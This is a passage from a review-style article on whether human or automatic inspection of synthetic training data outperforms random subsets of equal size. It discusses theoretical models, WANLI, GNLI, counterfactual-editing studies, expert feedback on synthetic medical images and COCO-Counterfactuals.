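Their formulas are easy to apply to bell curves. Suppose the generator's examples centre on 0 and the target's on 1, both with variance 1. A random subset then has a divergence of 0.50 from the target. If the inspector's probability of accepting an example also follows a bell curve with variance 1, the accepted examples centre halfway between the generator's centre and the inspector's, and their variance falls to one half.

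| Inspector's acceptance centres on | Accepted examples centre on | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (random subset) | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 |

An inspector who favours examples away from the target makes the set much worse. The row for 0 is more troubling, because that inspector has no wrong idea about the target and only prefers examples typical of the pool. The set's centre doesn't move, but the set loses its unusual examples and the divergence more than doubles. Centring acceptance exactly on the target improves the set only slightly, since the pool still pulls the accepted examples back. The best result comes from an inspector who overcompensates by favouring examples beyond the target. With these variances, inspection beats random selection only if acceptance centres between about 0.8 and 3.2.

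A more varied pool would help the inspector. If the generator's variance were 2, and the inspector's acceptance were centred on 2 with a variance of 2, the accepted examples would match the target exactly. Parakkal Unni and Kaski show that an exact match is possible only when the inspector accepts a broader range than the target covers. The generator must also produce every kind of example that the target contains, because accepting or rejecting examples cannot add kinds that are missing from the pool.

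A lower divergence does not guarantee a better model. Parakkal Unni and Kaski prove an upper limit on the model's error in use:

target error ≤ error on accepted examples + label disagreement + M√(2 × divergence),

where M is the largest possible error on a single example. If M is 1, the last term is already 1 for the random subset in the table, and a limit that high rules nothing out. At a divergence of 0.15 the term is still about 0.55. The formula is most useful for showing that wrong labels and unrepresentative inputs are separate costs, and that an inspector can reduce one while raising the other.

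### The experiments with a simulated expert

Parakkal Unni and Kaski tested their approach with a program in place of a human expert. The program approves or disapproves of each batch of generated data. If the generator's settings fall within a band around the target's settings, the program approves with a fixed probability, called its reliability. Otherwise, it approves with one minus that probability. At a reliability of 0.9 the feedback is mostly right, at 0.5 it is random, and at 0.1 it is mostly wrong. A second program, trained by trial and error, uses the feedback to adjust the generator.

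In one task, a model had to recover a hidden quantity from two noisy measurements. The generator started with settings outside the range used in the final test. The table gives the average final test error, over ten runs when there was one setting to adjust and over 15 starting regions when there were two.

| How the generator's settings changed | One setting | Two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from feedback, reliability 0.9 | 1.49 | 4.13 |
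| Learned from feedback, reliability 0.5 | 10.61 | 11.85 |
| Random moves, feedback not used for learning | 8.85 | 9.16 |
| Stayed in the starting region | 21.35 | 21.08 |

Reliable feedback clearly helped. But random moves alone removed more than half of the error that came from staying in the starting region, because they made the training data more varied. Coin-toss feedback did about as well as random moves. So did feedback with a reliability of 0.1 when there was one setting to adjust, with an error of 8.27.

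The other task used a simulated oscillator, a system like a weight on a spring. The average error was 0.056 with reliable feedback, 0.097 with coin-toss feedback and 0.512 with misleading feedback, so misleading feedback did much more harm than coin-toss feedback.

These experiments confirm that the mechanism can work when the expert knows where the target is. They don't test selection from a fixed pool, because the model trained on every batch, approved or not, and the feedback affected only what the generator produced next. The simulated expert also erred equally often in both directions. Parakkal Unni and Kaski warn that real experts can be biased or make correlated errors, and that a system optimized for their approval could amplify a systematic mistake.

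### What the two models predict for human inspectors

Together, the two models predict that inspection will help most when many of the pool's labels are systematically wrong and the inspector does not make the same mistakes as the generator. Crude text edits fit this description well, because almost any reader can spot a deletion that has changed a review's meaning. Inspection is less certain to help with fluent text from a language model, because the wording that caused the model's error may also mislead a tired reader.

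They also predict that inspection will do harm when the pool is fairly clean, the inspector prefers clear, typical examples, and the model will face something different in use. Such a pool has few wrong labels to remove, and each unusual example the inspector rejects makes the training set less like the target. If the training and target inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the last term in Parakkal Unni and Kaski's formula is M times the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. When M is 1, cutting wrong labels from 30% to 12.5% lowers the limit by 0.175, but a selection that moved the inputs 0.175 standard deviations further from the target would cancel that. The limit describes a worst case and is not a forecast, but it implies that the same inspected set could beat a random subset on an ordinary test and lose to it under distribution shift.

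Repeated inspection should reinforce any bias the checker has. Yi and colleagues analysed a checker, human or machine, with somewhat inaccurate beliefs. Filtering makes the trained model less erratic but shifts it towards those beliefs, so one round helps if the bias is small and hurts if it is large. If the model repeatedly generates new data for the same checker to filter, it ends up matching the checker's beliefs, right or wrong. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the checker, they had to filter each digit separately because the digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the set. Even then, the checker rejected too many of the less common forms.

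The label calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to accept every correct example, but participants in the INSPECTOR study tended to mark only texts they were confident about. Real inspectors therefore select by difficulty as well as by label. They keep the easy examples, as advised for a weak generator, even if their generator is strong. Studies also need to report how often inspectors accept correct examples and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall accuracy isn't enough to predict how clean the inspected data will be. The inspector who accepts 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones judges 84% of the pool correctly, a little below what Kang and colleagues measured, and ends up with a set that is 87.5% correct. One who accepts 80% of correct examples and 7% of wrong ones also judges 84% correctly, but ends up with a set that is about 96% correct.

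Feng and colleagues' theorem also requires a separate decision about each example. Accepting a whole group after reading a few of its members violates this requirement, and one misjudged group can add dozens of similar errors that will not cancel out. The acceptance model applies only if the inspector has some idea of the target. People who check labels usually have instructions about what counts as positive or hateful, but no information about the slang or products that will appear in the model's inputs next year.

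The classifiers in the theory are simple too. They are trained from scratch and draw one straight boundary, while developers usually fine-tune large networks already trained on language or images. Dohmatob and colleagues leave such non-linear models to future work. Freese and Theunissen found that how well selection works in neural networks depends on how redundant the data are and how examples interact. The value of one example can therefore change with what else is in the set, which an inspector cannot see when judging examples one at a time.

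Neither model includes an attacker. Misspelt text could count as a target in Parakkal Unni and Kaski's sense, in which case an inspector who rejects texts with typing errors would move the training set away from the target. But an attack such as DeepWordBug chooses misspellings based on the model it is attacking, so the target changes with every training run, and no fixed distribution of test data can represent it.

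## What do larger projects with human-reviewed synthetic data show?

The INSPECTOR pools held only a few hundred texts each. In other projects, people have reviewed from thousands to more than a hundred thousand synthetic examples, and one of the resulting training sets produced much more robust models. But none of the teams discussed here trained a second model on a random subset of the same pool, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from the reviewers. The projects still help answer narrower questions, such as how much reviewers change, how well models trained on unreviewed data do on similar tests, and how many bad examples there are to find.

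### WANLI

The largest project is *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), which dates from a time when language models were far weaker than they are now. It is a training set for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers started from MultiNLI, an existing set of 393,000 examples with hypotheses written by crowd workers.

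The researchers built the dataset in four stages. First, they trained a model on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. They grouped each of these ambiguous examples with four similar ones that had the same label. Second, they used GPT-3 to generate new examples that followed the pattern of each group, 372,404 in all. Third, a program removed obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, and kept the half of the remainder on which the MultiNLI model's predictions varied most. Finally, two crowd workers reviewed each of 118,724 examples, and could edit or discard an example as well as label it.

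Liu and colleagues dropped an example if either worker discarded it, which left 107,885 examples. They accepted an edit only if both workers had edited the example, and these edited examples make up 3.54% of the final set. When the workers chose different labels, the team picked one of the two at random.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on different datasets. HANS tests whether a model wrongly predicts that a hypothesis follows from a premise because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to cause errors in existing models.

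| Training set | Examples | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.08 | 32.37 |
| Random subset of MultiNLI | 103,000 | 71.15 | 28.99 |
| MultiNLI plus WANLI | 496,000 | 82.00 | 36.78 |
| MultiNLI with 103,000 random examples swapped for WANLI | 393,000 | 83.10 | 36.46 |
| WANLI alone | 103,000 | 89.28 | 41.12 |

Models trained on WANLI alone did better on all eight out-of-distribution tests than models trained on MultiNLI, which is nearly four times larger. Replacing some of the MultiNLI data with WANLI raised accuracy by five points on HANS and four on ANLI. The total size stayed fixed, so these gains can't come from extra data. They aren't explained by the novelty of the added data either, because when Liu and colleagues swapped in two other datasets the same way, HANS accuracy rose by less than two points with one and fell by about as much with the other.

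The ANLI gain somewhat overstates the improvement, because ANLI's writers were trying to fool models trained partly on MultiNLI. The WANLI model also did worse on MultiNLI's own development set, where accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

These runs compare WANLI and MultiNLI data. The two differ in who wrote the text, which patterns it follows, how it was filtered and who labelled it, and any of these differences could have produced the gains. The random subset in the table also comes from MultiNLI, not from GPT-3's output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the stages separately, because each variation would have needed a new dataset with its own human annotation.

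That is a good reason for not varying the starting examples or the prompts, but a weaker one for not varying the review. GPT-3 had imitated five examples that shared a label, so every new example already had an intended label. Training on the same texts with those labels would have required no new annotation, and a training run on WANLI took about three hours. No later study appears to have made this comparison.

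### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers probably contributed mainly by relabelling examples. The filter had kept equal numbers of examples for each intended label, so about a third of the final set would be contradictions if the reviewers had confirmed every label, but only 15% are. If the reviewed examples were as balanced as the filtered set, then even if all 10,839 discarded examples were intended contradictions, the reviewers must have given a different label to some 12,600 others, or 12% of the final set. The true figure is probably higher, since they are unlikely to have discarded only intended contradictions.

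Relabelling can help even when few examples are checked. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, a simulated expert checked 180 examples and simple classifiers extended its judgments to the rest. This was enough for the trained models to begin outperforming GPT-3. So the WANLI review may well have helped, but by adding information rather than by choosing better examples.

However, the new labels were far from certain. On examples that neither worker edited, the workers' agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers independently relabelled 80 disputed examples and agreed on only 49%. Many of these examples were ambiguous. In one, the premise reported that violent crime had dropped "by almost half", and the hypothesis was that it had not dropped by half.

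Liu and colleagues noticed that many edits greatly simplified the examples and often brought back the giveaway patterns that earlier researchers had found in human-written datasets. They therefore kept an edit only when both workers had edited the example. It is reasonable to suspect that the rejected edits would have harmed a model, but they did not train one on those edits to measure the effect.

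Review also cost far more than generating the text, at about $28,500 (12 cents per worker per example) compared with $678. With the money it spent on review, the team could have generated about 40 times as much unreviewed text.

### Unreviewed data for similar tasks

A large unreviewed dataset can beat WANLI on some tests. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had one language model write premises in 38 domains, from legal documents to song lyrics. Another model, tuned on MultiNLI, added hypotheses and labels. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has 671,000 training examples and was built without human review. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of 500 examples, the generated label matched their majority label 80% of the time.

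They trained T5 language models of three sizes on each dataset. The tests included TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for detecting statements that a source text does not support. Guessing would score 50 on TRUE, and a perfect model would score 100.

| Model size | TRUE, WANLI | TRUE, GNLI | ANLI, WANLI | ANLI, GNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.21 | 72.06 | 36.41 | 33.00 |
| Large | 79.72 | 84.72 | 48.03 | 45.72 |
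| XXL | 83.72 | 85.75 | 60.00 | 57.87 |

Models trained on GNLI, which wasn't reviewed, did better on TRUE than models trained on the human-reviewed WANLI, even though about a fifth of GNLI's labels were doubtful. On ANLI, the WANLI models did better at every model size. GNLI is more than six times larger than WANLI, covers more kinds of text and came from different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review. It does show that review isn't necessary for good out-of-distribution results, at least when it's practical to generate enough data to make up for wrong labels.

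Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, took datasets of claims paired with evidence, including WANLI, and replaced a growing share of the claims with ones GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of evidence texts. They kept the size of the training set fixed, and nobody reviewed the new claims individually. In one experiment, they trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

| Training sets | Test set | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, all claims synthetic |
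|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, SciFact | WANLI | 69.98 | 64.36 |
| WANLI, SciFact | FEVER | 83.01 | 76.01 |
| FEVER, WANLI | SciFact | 71.76 | 64.41 |

Accuracy fell by six to seven points in each case. This is the best evidence among these projects that human involvement matters under distribution shift when size is held constant. Label balance probably doesn't explain the drop, because Ashok and May corrected it by telling GPT-3.5 which label to write for. When left to choose, GPT-3.5 made about 90% of its claims true, compared with 33–60% in the original datasets.

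But the experiment varies the claims themselves as well as whether people checked them. People wrote SciFact's claims, for example, whereas GPT-3 wrote most of WANLI's and people reviewed them. The experiment therefore compares claims that people wrote or reviewed with GPT-3.5 claims that no one checked. It does not show whether reviewing GPT-3.5's claims would have closed the gap. Testing that would require training on those same claims with and without human corrections.

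Ashok and May also found that including just 125 human-made examples in a training set of 5,000 reliably improved results on ordinary tests. They found no similar gain on out-of-distribution tests, where accuracy declined steadily as the synthetic share rose. A developer who reviews a small part of a dataset may therefore see a benefit on ordinary tests that does not carry over to new kinds of data.

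### How many bad examples are there to find?

Some methods of altering text introduce very few errors, which leaves little for inspection to remove. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) altered texts from six datasets of news topics, user requests and reviews. They read a random tenth of the altered texts and judged whether each kept the meaning and label of its original.

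The table's last column shows how much larger a random subset would have to be to match a set from which a perfect inspector had removed every invalid text. The calculation uses the previous section's estimate for random label errors.

| Method | Valid texts | Extra random data needed to match perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or Llama-3 | 100% | none |
| Back-translation | 98–99% | 4–9% |
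| Inserting or replacing words | 95–97% | 13–23% |

For these methods, a developer could match a perfect inspector by generating at most a quarter more text. But most of the faults in the inserted and replaced words were wrong names, and the estimate would not hold if those errors followed a pattern. About 80% of the back-translation outputs were duplicates, which a program can remove without human help.

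Cegin and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the invalid texts, so their study shows how many texts were invalid but not the effect of removing them. Changing a few words was also fairly unlikely to change the correct label in their tasks, since a news story about sport is usually still about sport afterwards. Review has a larger potential benefit where the label depends on fine distinctions, as in WANLI, where reviewers discarded 9% of the examples and relabelled at least another tenth. INSPECTOR's pools included texts with randomly deleted words, so they may have had more errors than Cegin and colleagues found.

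### Reading for patterns

Inspectors can also read a small number of examples, identify a recurring fault and fix it throughout the dataset with a program. *NeMo-Inspector* (Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina, 2025) describes a tool developed at NVIDIA for this kind of work. The tool sorts and compares a model's outputs, and lets users label or edit them one at a time or in batches.

They first used it on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems that a program had altered to test robustness. A language model answered each problem 50 times, and the team looked at the problems on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Some of the worst contained two questions, so it was unclear which one to answer. Cleaning up such faults reduced the share of bad problems from 46.99% to 19.51%. These figures come from ten problems per type of alteration, drawn only from those the model got wrong, so they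 don't describe the whole dataset. GSM-Plus is also a test set, so cleaning it makes the measurement fairer but doesn't make any model more robust.

The paper's two accuracy gains come from a separate project on models that solve mathematics problems by writing text and code. The team found that the models often wrote code that failed, and then could not recover from the error. Generating the code again after an error raised accuracy by 1.92% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gitman and colleagues describe this fix as a change to how the models produced answers, not to the data they trained on.

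The other gain did come from changing training data. The team noticed that models reasoned correctly but made arithmetic mistakes when combining several operations in one step. The team then rewrote the synthetic training solutions with one operation per step. A Llama-3 model fine-tuned on these solutions scored 4.17% higher on GSM8K, the unaltered school problems.

This compares rewritten solutions with the originals, and suggests that people can find a fault worth fixing. It doesn't test whether people select better examples than random sampling does, because people didn't select any examples. Gitman and colleagues report no control with a random subset of equal size. They also don't report the fine-tuned model's results on GSM-Plus, which was built to measure robustness, although they had just cleaned it.

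### A pathologist's verdicts on synthetic cells

Medical researchers often ask doctors to rate synthetic images only to check that the generator works. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), for example, dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images of skin conditions for realism. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (2023), Sun, Butte and colleagues went further and used an expert's ratings to improve the training data.

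In one project, researchers trained an image generator on 2,048 real images of bone marrow cells, 128 for each of 16 cell types. A pathologist then examined 3,936 synthetic images and flagged those with an implausible feature, such as a nucleus of the wrong shape. The pathologist rejected 62% of the images overall and about 85% of those for one cell type. The synthetic images had far more flaws for an inspector to find than the paraphrased texts did.

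Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the pathologist's verdicts, rather than training a classifier on the accepted images. They used the model's predictions to retrain the generator, which then made new images. To test the result, they trained classifiers on sets that again had 128 images per cell type and tested them on 512 real images. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of cells of each type that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that type.

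| Training images | F1 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.33 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.47 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback | 71.80 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's feedback plus mislabelled real images | 75.80 |
| Real | 79.03 |

In the fourth row, the model that predicted verdicts was also trained on real images that the team had deliberately paired with wrong cell types. Without those images, the pathologist's feedback still closed more than half of the gap between synthetic and real images. Automatic feedback, from a classifier that checked whether each image matched its cell type, closed about a sixth of it.

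The feedback also made the synthetic images more varied. On one measure, the share of real images with a close synthetic counterpart rose from 57% to 85%. This conflicts with the worry that inspectors narrow a dataset by favouring typical examples. The variety may have increased because a retrained generator can produce good images of kinds it previously got wrong.

Expert judgments were not entirely stable, though. The pathologist accepted 38% of the original generator's images in the feedback round, but in a later evaluation an expert accepted only 21% of a new sample from the same generator. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the same person did both reviews. After retraining, the generator's acceptance rate was 75%.

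This experiment isolates the value of expert feedback to a generator, at equal training size, better than WANLI isolates the value of review. But the test images came from the same archive as the training images, so the experiment did not measure performance under distribution shift. It also did not test whether an expert's choice of images beats random selection. The team could have tested this with the data it had, by training one classifier on the 1,484 images the pathologist accepted and others on random draws of 1,484 from the full 3,936, with the same number of each cell type.

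## Do human-edited examples beat an equal number of others?

People can also write training examples instead of choosing them, usually by editing existing ones. Several teams have compared human-edited examples with an equal number of others. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2023 and concern counterfactual examples, which are existing examples edited just enough to change the correct label.

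Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a pair of examples from natural language inference. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The original hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

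Researchers expected such pairs to make models more robust. If most hypotheses about children in a dataset happen to follow from their premises, a model can use the word "children" as a clue, and it will fail on data where the coincidence doesn't hold. In the edited pair, "children" appears once with each label, so only the changed word can explain the change of label.

### What happened when the sizes were equal

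In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit about 1,670 examples from SNLI, a large inference dataset, which produced about 6,600 edits. The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary test examples and on test examples that workers had edited.

| Training set | Ordinary test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
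| 1,670 ordinary examples | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| The same examples plus their edits (8,300) | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 ordinary examples | 90.4 | 64.3 |

The edits seem to help on both tests when compared with the first row. But compared with an equal number of ordinary examples, they lower the score on the ordinary test by four points and raise it on the edited test by almost 12. Each training set did better on the test that resembled it, so neither test shows which set makes a model more robust in general.

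Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used a more neutral test, MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources of text. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited examples, on 8,300 ordinary ones, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the ordinary set five times so that their result would not depend on a single sample.

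The edited set improved accuracy over the originals alone, but no more than an ordinary set of the same size did, so the gain may have come from the extra data. Joshi and He made a similar comparison over five runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on ordinary data. BERT, an older model, scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data.

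Huang and colleagues also ran challenge tests for spelling errors, numerical reasoning, logic and other difficulties. The edited and ordinary sets gave similar results on most of them. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Models trained with the edits did worse on it than models trained on the originals alone. Joshi and He found the same weakness, with 49.6% accuracy for edited data and 57.5% for ordinary data. An even larger share of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions in the edited set, so the edits had strengthened a misleading clue they were supposed to remove.

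One likely reason the edits did poorly is that they repeat most of the original wording. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set. The originals contained 21,500, the originals with their edits 42,500, and the ordinary set of equal size 60,200. The more varied sets had better results, but three are too few to establish that variety was the cause. Editing may not save time either, since earlier research suggested that workers need about as long to edit an example as to write a new one.

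### Correct labels, narrow edits

Joshi and He tested the role of variety more directly. They sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words, swapping single words or changing numbers, and trained each model on 700 originals plus 700 edits of one type. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on test examples made by insertion, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. On test examples made by adding or removing a negation, the insertion model scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3%.

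In the pizza example, if editors always change the verb, the model learns that the verb decides the label. It may then miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children", because the number never changed in its training pairs. The same can happen with any other word that matters but that editors leave unchanged.

Joshi and He also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Its inputs are either reliable features, which always predict the label, or misleading ones, which stop predicting it once the model is deployed. If the edits change only some of the reliable features, training can't separate the unedited reliable features from the misleading ones. In their set-up, training with edits gives a larger error than training without them whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal, measured by squared strength. The 77% figure depends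 on the assumption that both kinds of feature are equally strong.

Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when more types of edit were added to a training set held at 1,400 examples. With all the types included, the edited set beat an ordinary set of the same size. The advantage disappeared above about 2,000 examples, probably because further ordinary examples kept adding variety while further edits mostly repeated the same kinds of change.

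### Human edits against machine edits

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. The human edits came from earlier projects, and the machine edits came from Polyjuice (which uses a version of GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT. Every training set had the same number of examples. One set contained only unedited originals. In the others, edits made up half of the examples for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

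They trained RoBERTa five times on each set and tested it on three sexism datasets and four hate-speech datasets from other sources, plus a collection of deliberately difficult cases. On these out-of-distribution tests, human edits gave the best average result for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the human ones, especially for sexism, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Human edits also beat the unedited originals on both tasks, unlike in the inference experiments.

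Sen and colleagues also estimated how much usable information about the label a model could get from each test text. A negative value means the text misled the model more than it helped. For hate speech, the out-of-distribution average was −0.19 after training on originals alone and 0.17 after training on originals with a mixture of human and machine edits. For sexism, the average rose from −0.05 to 0.10.

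Nearly all the main differences were statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for the choice of test texts. With tens of thousands of texts, even a small difference comes out significant. The repeated runs are better evidence that the ranking is stable.

Many of the machine edits failed to change the correct label. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", and the training set recorded the new sentence as not sexist. Such an error does more damage than an ordinary wrong label because it pairs two almost identical sentences with opposite labels, so the model learns that the changed word, here "less", makes a sentence harmless. Some of ChatGPT's edits were refusals to write hate speech, but they entered the training set as examples of hate speech.

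Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each of the three programs for each task. Across the programs, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had failed to flip the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies that roughly four-fifths of the other two programs' edits failed. If these samples were typical and the original labels were right, about 4% of the labels in ChatGPT's sexism training set were wrong, compared with about 21% in its hate-speech set. This fits the finding that ChatGPT's edits came closer to human ones for sexism.

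People had also checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, while nobody checked the machine edits individually before training. The human advantage could therefore come from either the writing or the checking. Sen and colleagues conclude that machine edits need manual vetting, but they did not train a model on vetted machine edits, so their results suggest that vetting is worthwhile without measuring its benefit.

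### Machine edits that did almost as well

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to make larger changes. The program extracts the topics of a film-review sentence, such as "motorcycle" and "game". A language model tuned on reviews of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence containing those topics. For example, "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" became "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer."

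To control for size, they built training sets of 8,173 sentences, with 2,203 edits and the rest ordinary review sentences. The table gives average accuracy over 30 seeds. For their own method, it shows the version that keeps a neutral opening from the original sentence.

| Training set | Tweets | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | Human-edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences only | 77.94 | 94.71 | 90.35 | 92.07 |
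| With human edits | 80.30 | 94.52 | 91.87 | 96.06 |
| With the new machine edits | 78.72 | 94.76 | 91.87 | 94.75 |
| With antonym swaps by an older program | 77.62 | 94.23 | 90.98 | 94.17 |

The new machine edits matched the human ones on Amazon reviews, were slightly ahead on Yelp reviews and were 1.6 points behind on tweets. The human edits beat ordinary data by 2.4 points on tweets and 1.5 on Amazon reviews, and by more on human-edited reviews, as one would expect. Single runs had standard deviations of up to 1.7 points on tweets and 1.0 on Amazon reviews, but averages over 30 seeds vary much less, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the human edits' lead on either.

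The machine edits did this even though most were faulty. When the researchers judged 50 of them without seeing the intended label, only 46% had clearly changed the sentiment, counting ungrammatical sentences as failures. Since edits made up 27% of the training set, faulty edits made up at most about 15%.

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) also found in *CORE* that varied but error-prone machine edits can work well. Their program searches a large body of text for phrases with the opposite meaning and gives them to GPT-3 as material for its edits. They added about 1,700 examples to a full set of film reviews and tested the models on SST-2, the film-review sentences used in the INSPECTOR study. Accuracy was 84.6% with nothing added, 88.2% with human edits and 90.8% with CORE's edits. A hand check found that 41% of CORE's edits had the wrong label, but those errors made up less than 3% of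 the whole training set.

Adding the same number of ordinary reviews lowered accuracy to 73.2%. The drop may reflect the reviews' source rather than the lack of edits, because they came from Amazon instead of the original film-review site. For language inference, Dixit and colleagues compared CORE's unchecked edits with a similar number of WANLI's human-reviewed examples. Accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, was 72.6% with CORE's edits and 70.9% with WANLI's examples.

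### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. The inference experiments compare human edits with ordinary human-written data, while the main results of the later studies compare them with machine edits. Human edits can beat poor machine edits and still be no better than ordinary data.

That is only part of the explanation, because the later studies also tested ordinary data, and human edits usually beat it. The experiments also differed in task and in how much of the training set the edits replaced.

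| Experiment | Task | Edits as share of training set | Human edits against ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Inference | 80% | No better |
| Sen and colleagues | Hate speech | 50% | Better |
| Howard and colleagues | Sentiment | 27% | Better on two of three outside sources |
| Sen and colleagues | Sexism | 25% | Better |

A small share of edited examples may stop a model from relying on misleading clues, while the ordinary examples still supply variety. When 80% of the examples are edited, the loss of variety may outweigh that benefit. Editing may also work better for sentiment and abusive language than for inference, because a few words often decide the label in those tasks, while an inference can depend on almost any word. The only experiment in the table with a very high share of edits was also the only one on inference, so these results cannot distinguish between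 the two explanations.

### Tests since 2025

Researchers have largely replaced human editors with language models, as *COFFEQA* (2026) describes, and now use human edits mainly as test material. Searches turn up no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses current models to repeat the equal-size comparison between human edits and other data. Newer models would probably flip labels more reliably than those of 2022 and 2023. *iFlip* (2026), which asks a model to revise its edits in response to feedback, reports almost twice the flip rate of methods that prompt a model once.

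Machine edits still help in some recent training experiments. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), they generally improved robustness on a multilingual topic-classification task. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports 62.8% accuracy on counterfactual test pairs with the original data, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with constrained, validated edits. The program wrote the two sets of edits differently and validated only the second, so the six-point gap can't be attributed to checking alone. *Macro* (2026) adds edits to the training set only if a model assigns them the intended label, so no person is involved.

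Human edits may also help better models less. Training on edited data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy where it had slightly raised BERT's, which Joshi and He attribute to RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining. The trend could plausibly extend to today's much larger models, but nobody has tested this with human edits.

### From editing to inspection

Editors add text that was never in the pool, so we can't infer much about selection from whether their edits help. The warning about variety still applies to selection, though. The inference edits mostly had sound labels, but they did no better than an equal number of ordinary examples that were more varied.

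One counterfactual project did test selection by people. For *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) changed one noun in each of thousands of photo captions, such as "remote" to "toy", and used an image generator to make a matching picture for each version. For each of the 34,820 pictures, annotators chose whether the original caption, the altered one, both or neither fitted. They chose the intended caption for 73% of the pictures.

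The team then trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on about 13,900 real pairs plus synthetic ones. One arm used 20,385 synthetic pairs that had passed the human check, and the other used 20,894 sampled from the whole dataset, including pairs that had failed. Both were tested on Flickr30k, which contains photographs from a different source, so apart from the small difference in size, this is close to comparing inspection with random sampling under distribution shift. The average retrieval score over 25 seeds was 89.36 with the checked pairs and 89.53 with the sampled pairs.

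Inspection brought no benefit here, but there was little to gain, since even the better synthetic set added less than half a point to the score of 89.06 from real pairs alone. Many of the rejected pairs were usable. When Le and colleagues examined 100 of them, 15 had no significant fault, and in another 15 both captions were true, for example where "kids" had been changed to "girls". In others, the pictures lacked only a minor detail, such as a tray.

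The check also changed the composition of the set. Annotators rejected 45% of the pairs in which the changed noun referred to people (1,864 of 4,117), compared with 27% of pairs overall. Flickr30k consists largely of photographs of people, so the check may have removed a disproportionate share of the pictures most relevant to the test.

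## Do automatic filters beat random subsets of the same size?

Many more controlled experiments have tested selection by programs than selection by people, because automatic selection is quick to repeat. INSPECTOR's participants spent 20 minutes on a few hundred texts, while *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored ten million synthetic images in about an hour and a half. Once a program has scored a pool, researchers can take subsets of any size from it and compare them with random subsets of the same size, as *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* recommends.

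Experiments that compare automatic filters with random subsets of the same size show which selection criteria beat chance. Human inspectors may use the same criteria, though these experiments don't measure human judgment. Filters that keep the clearest or most typical examples have often done worse than a random subset. Filters that preserve variety have sometimes done better, mainly on out-of-distribution tests. None of the studies discussed here measured an attack success rate, so their evidence is mostly about distribution shift.

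### Easy, hard and ambiguous examples

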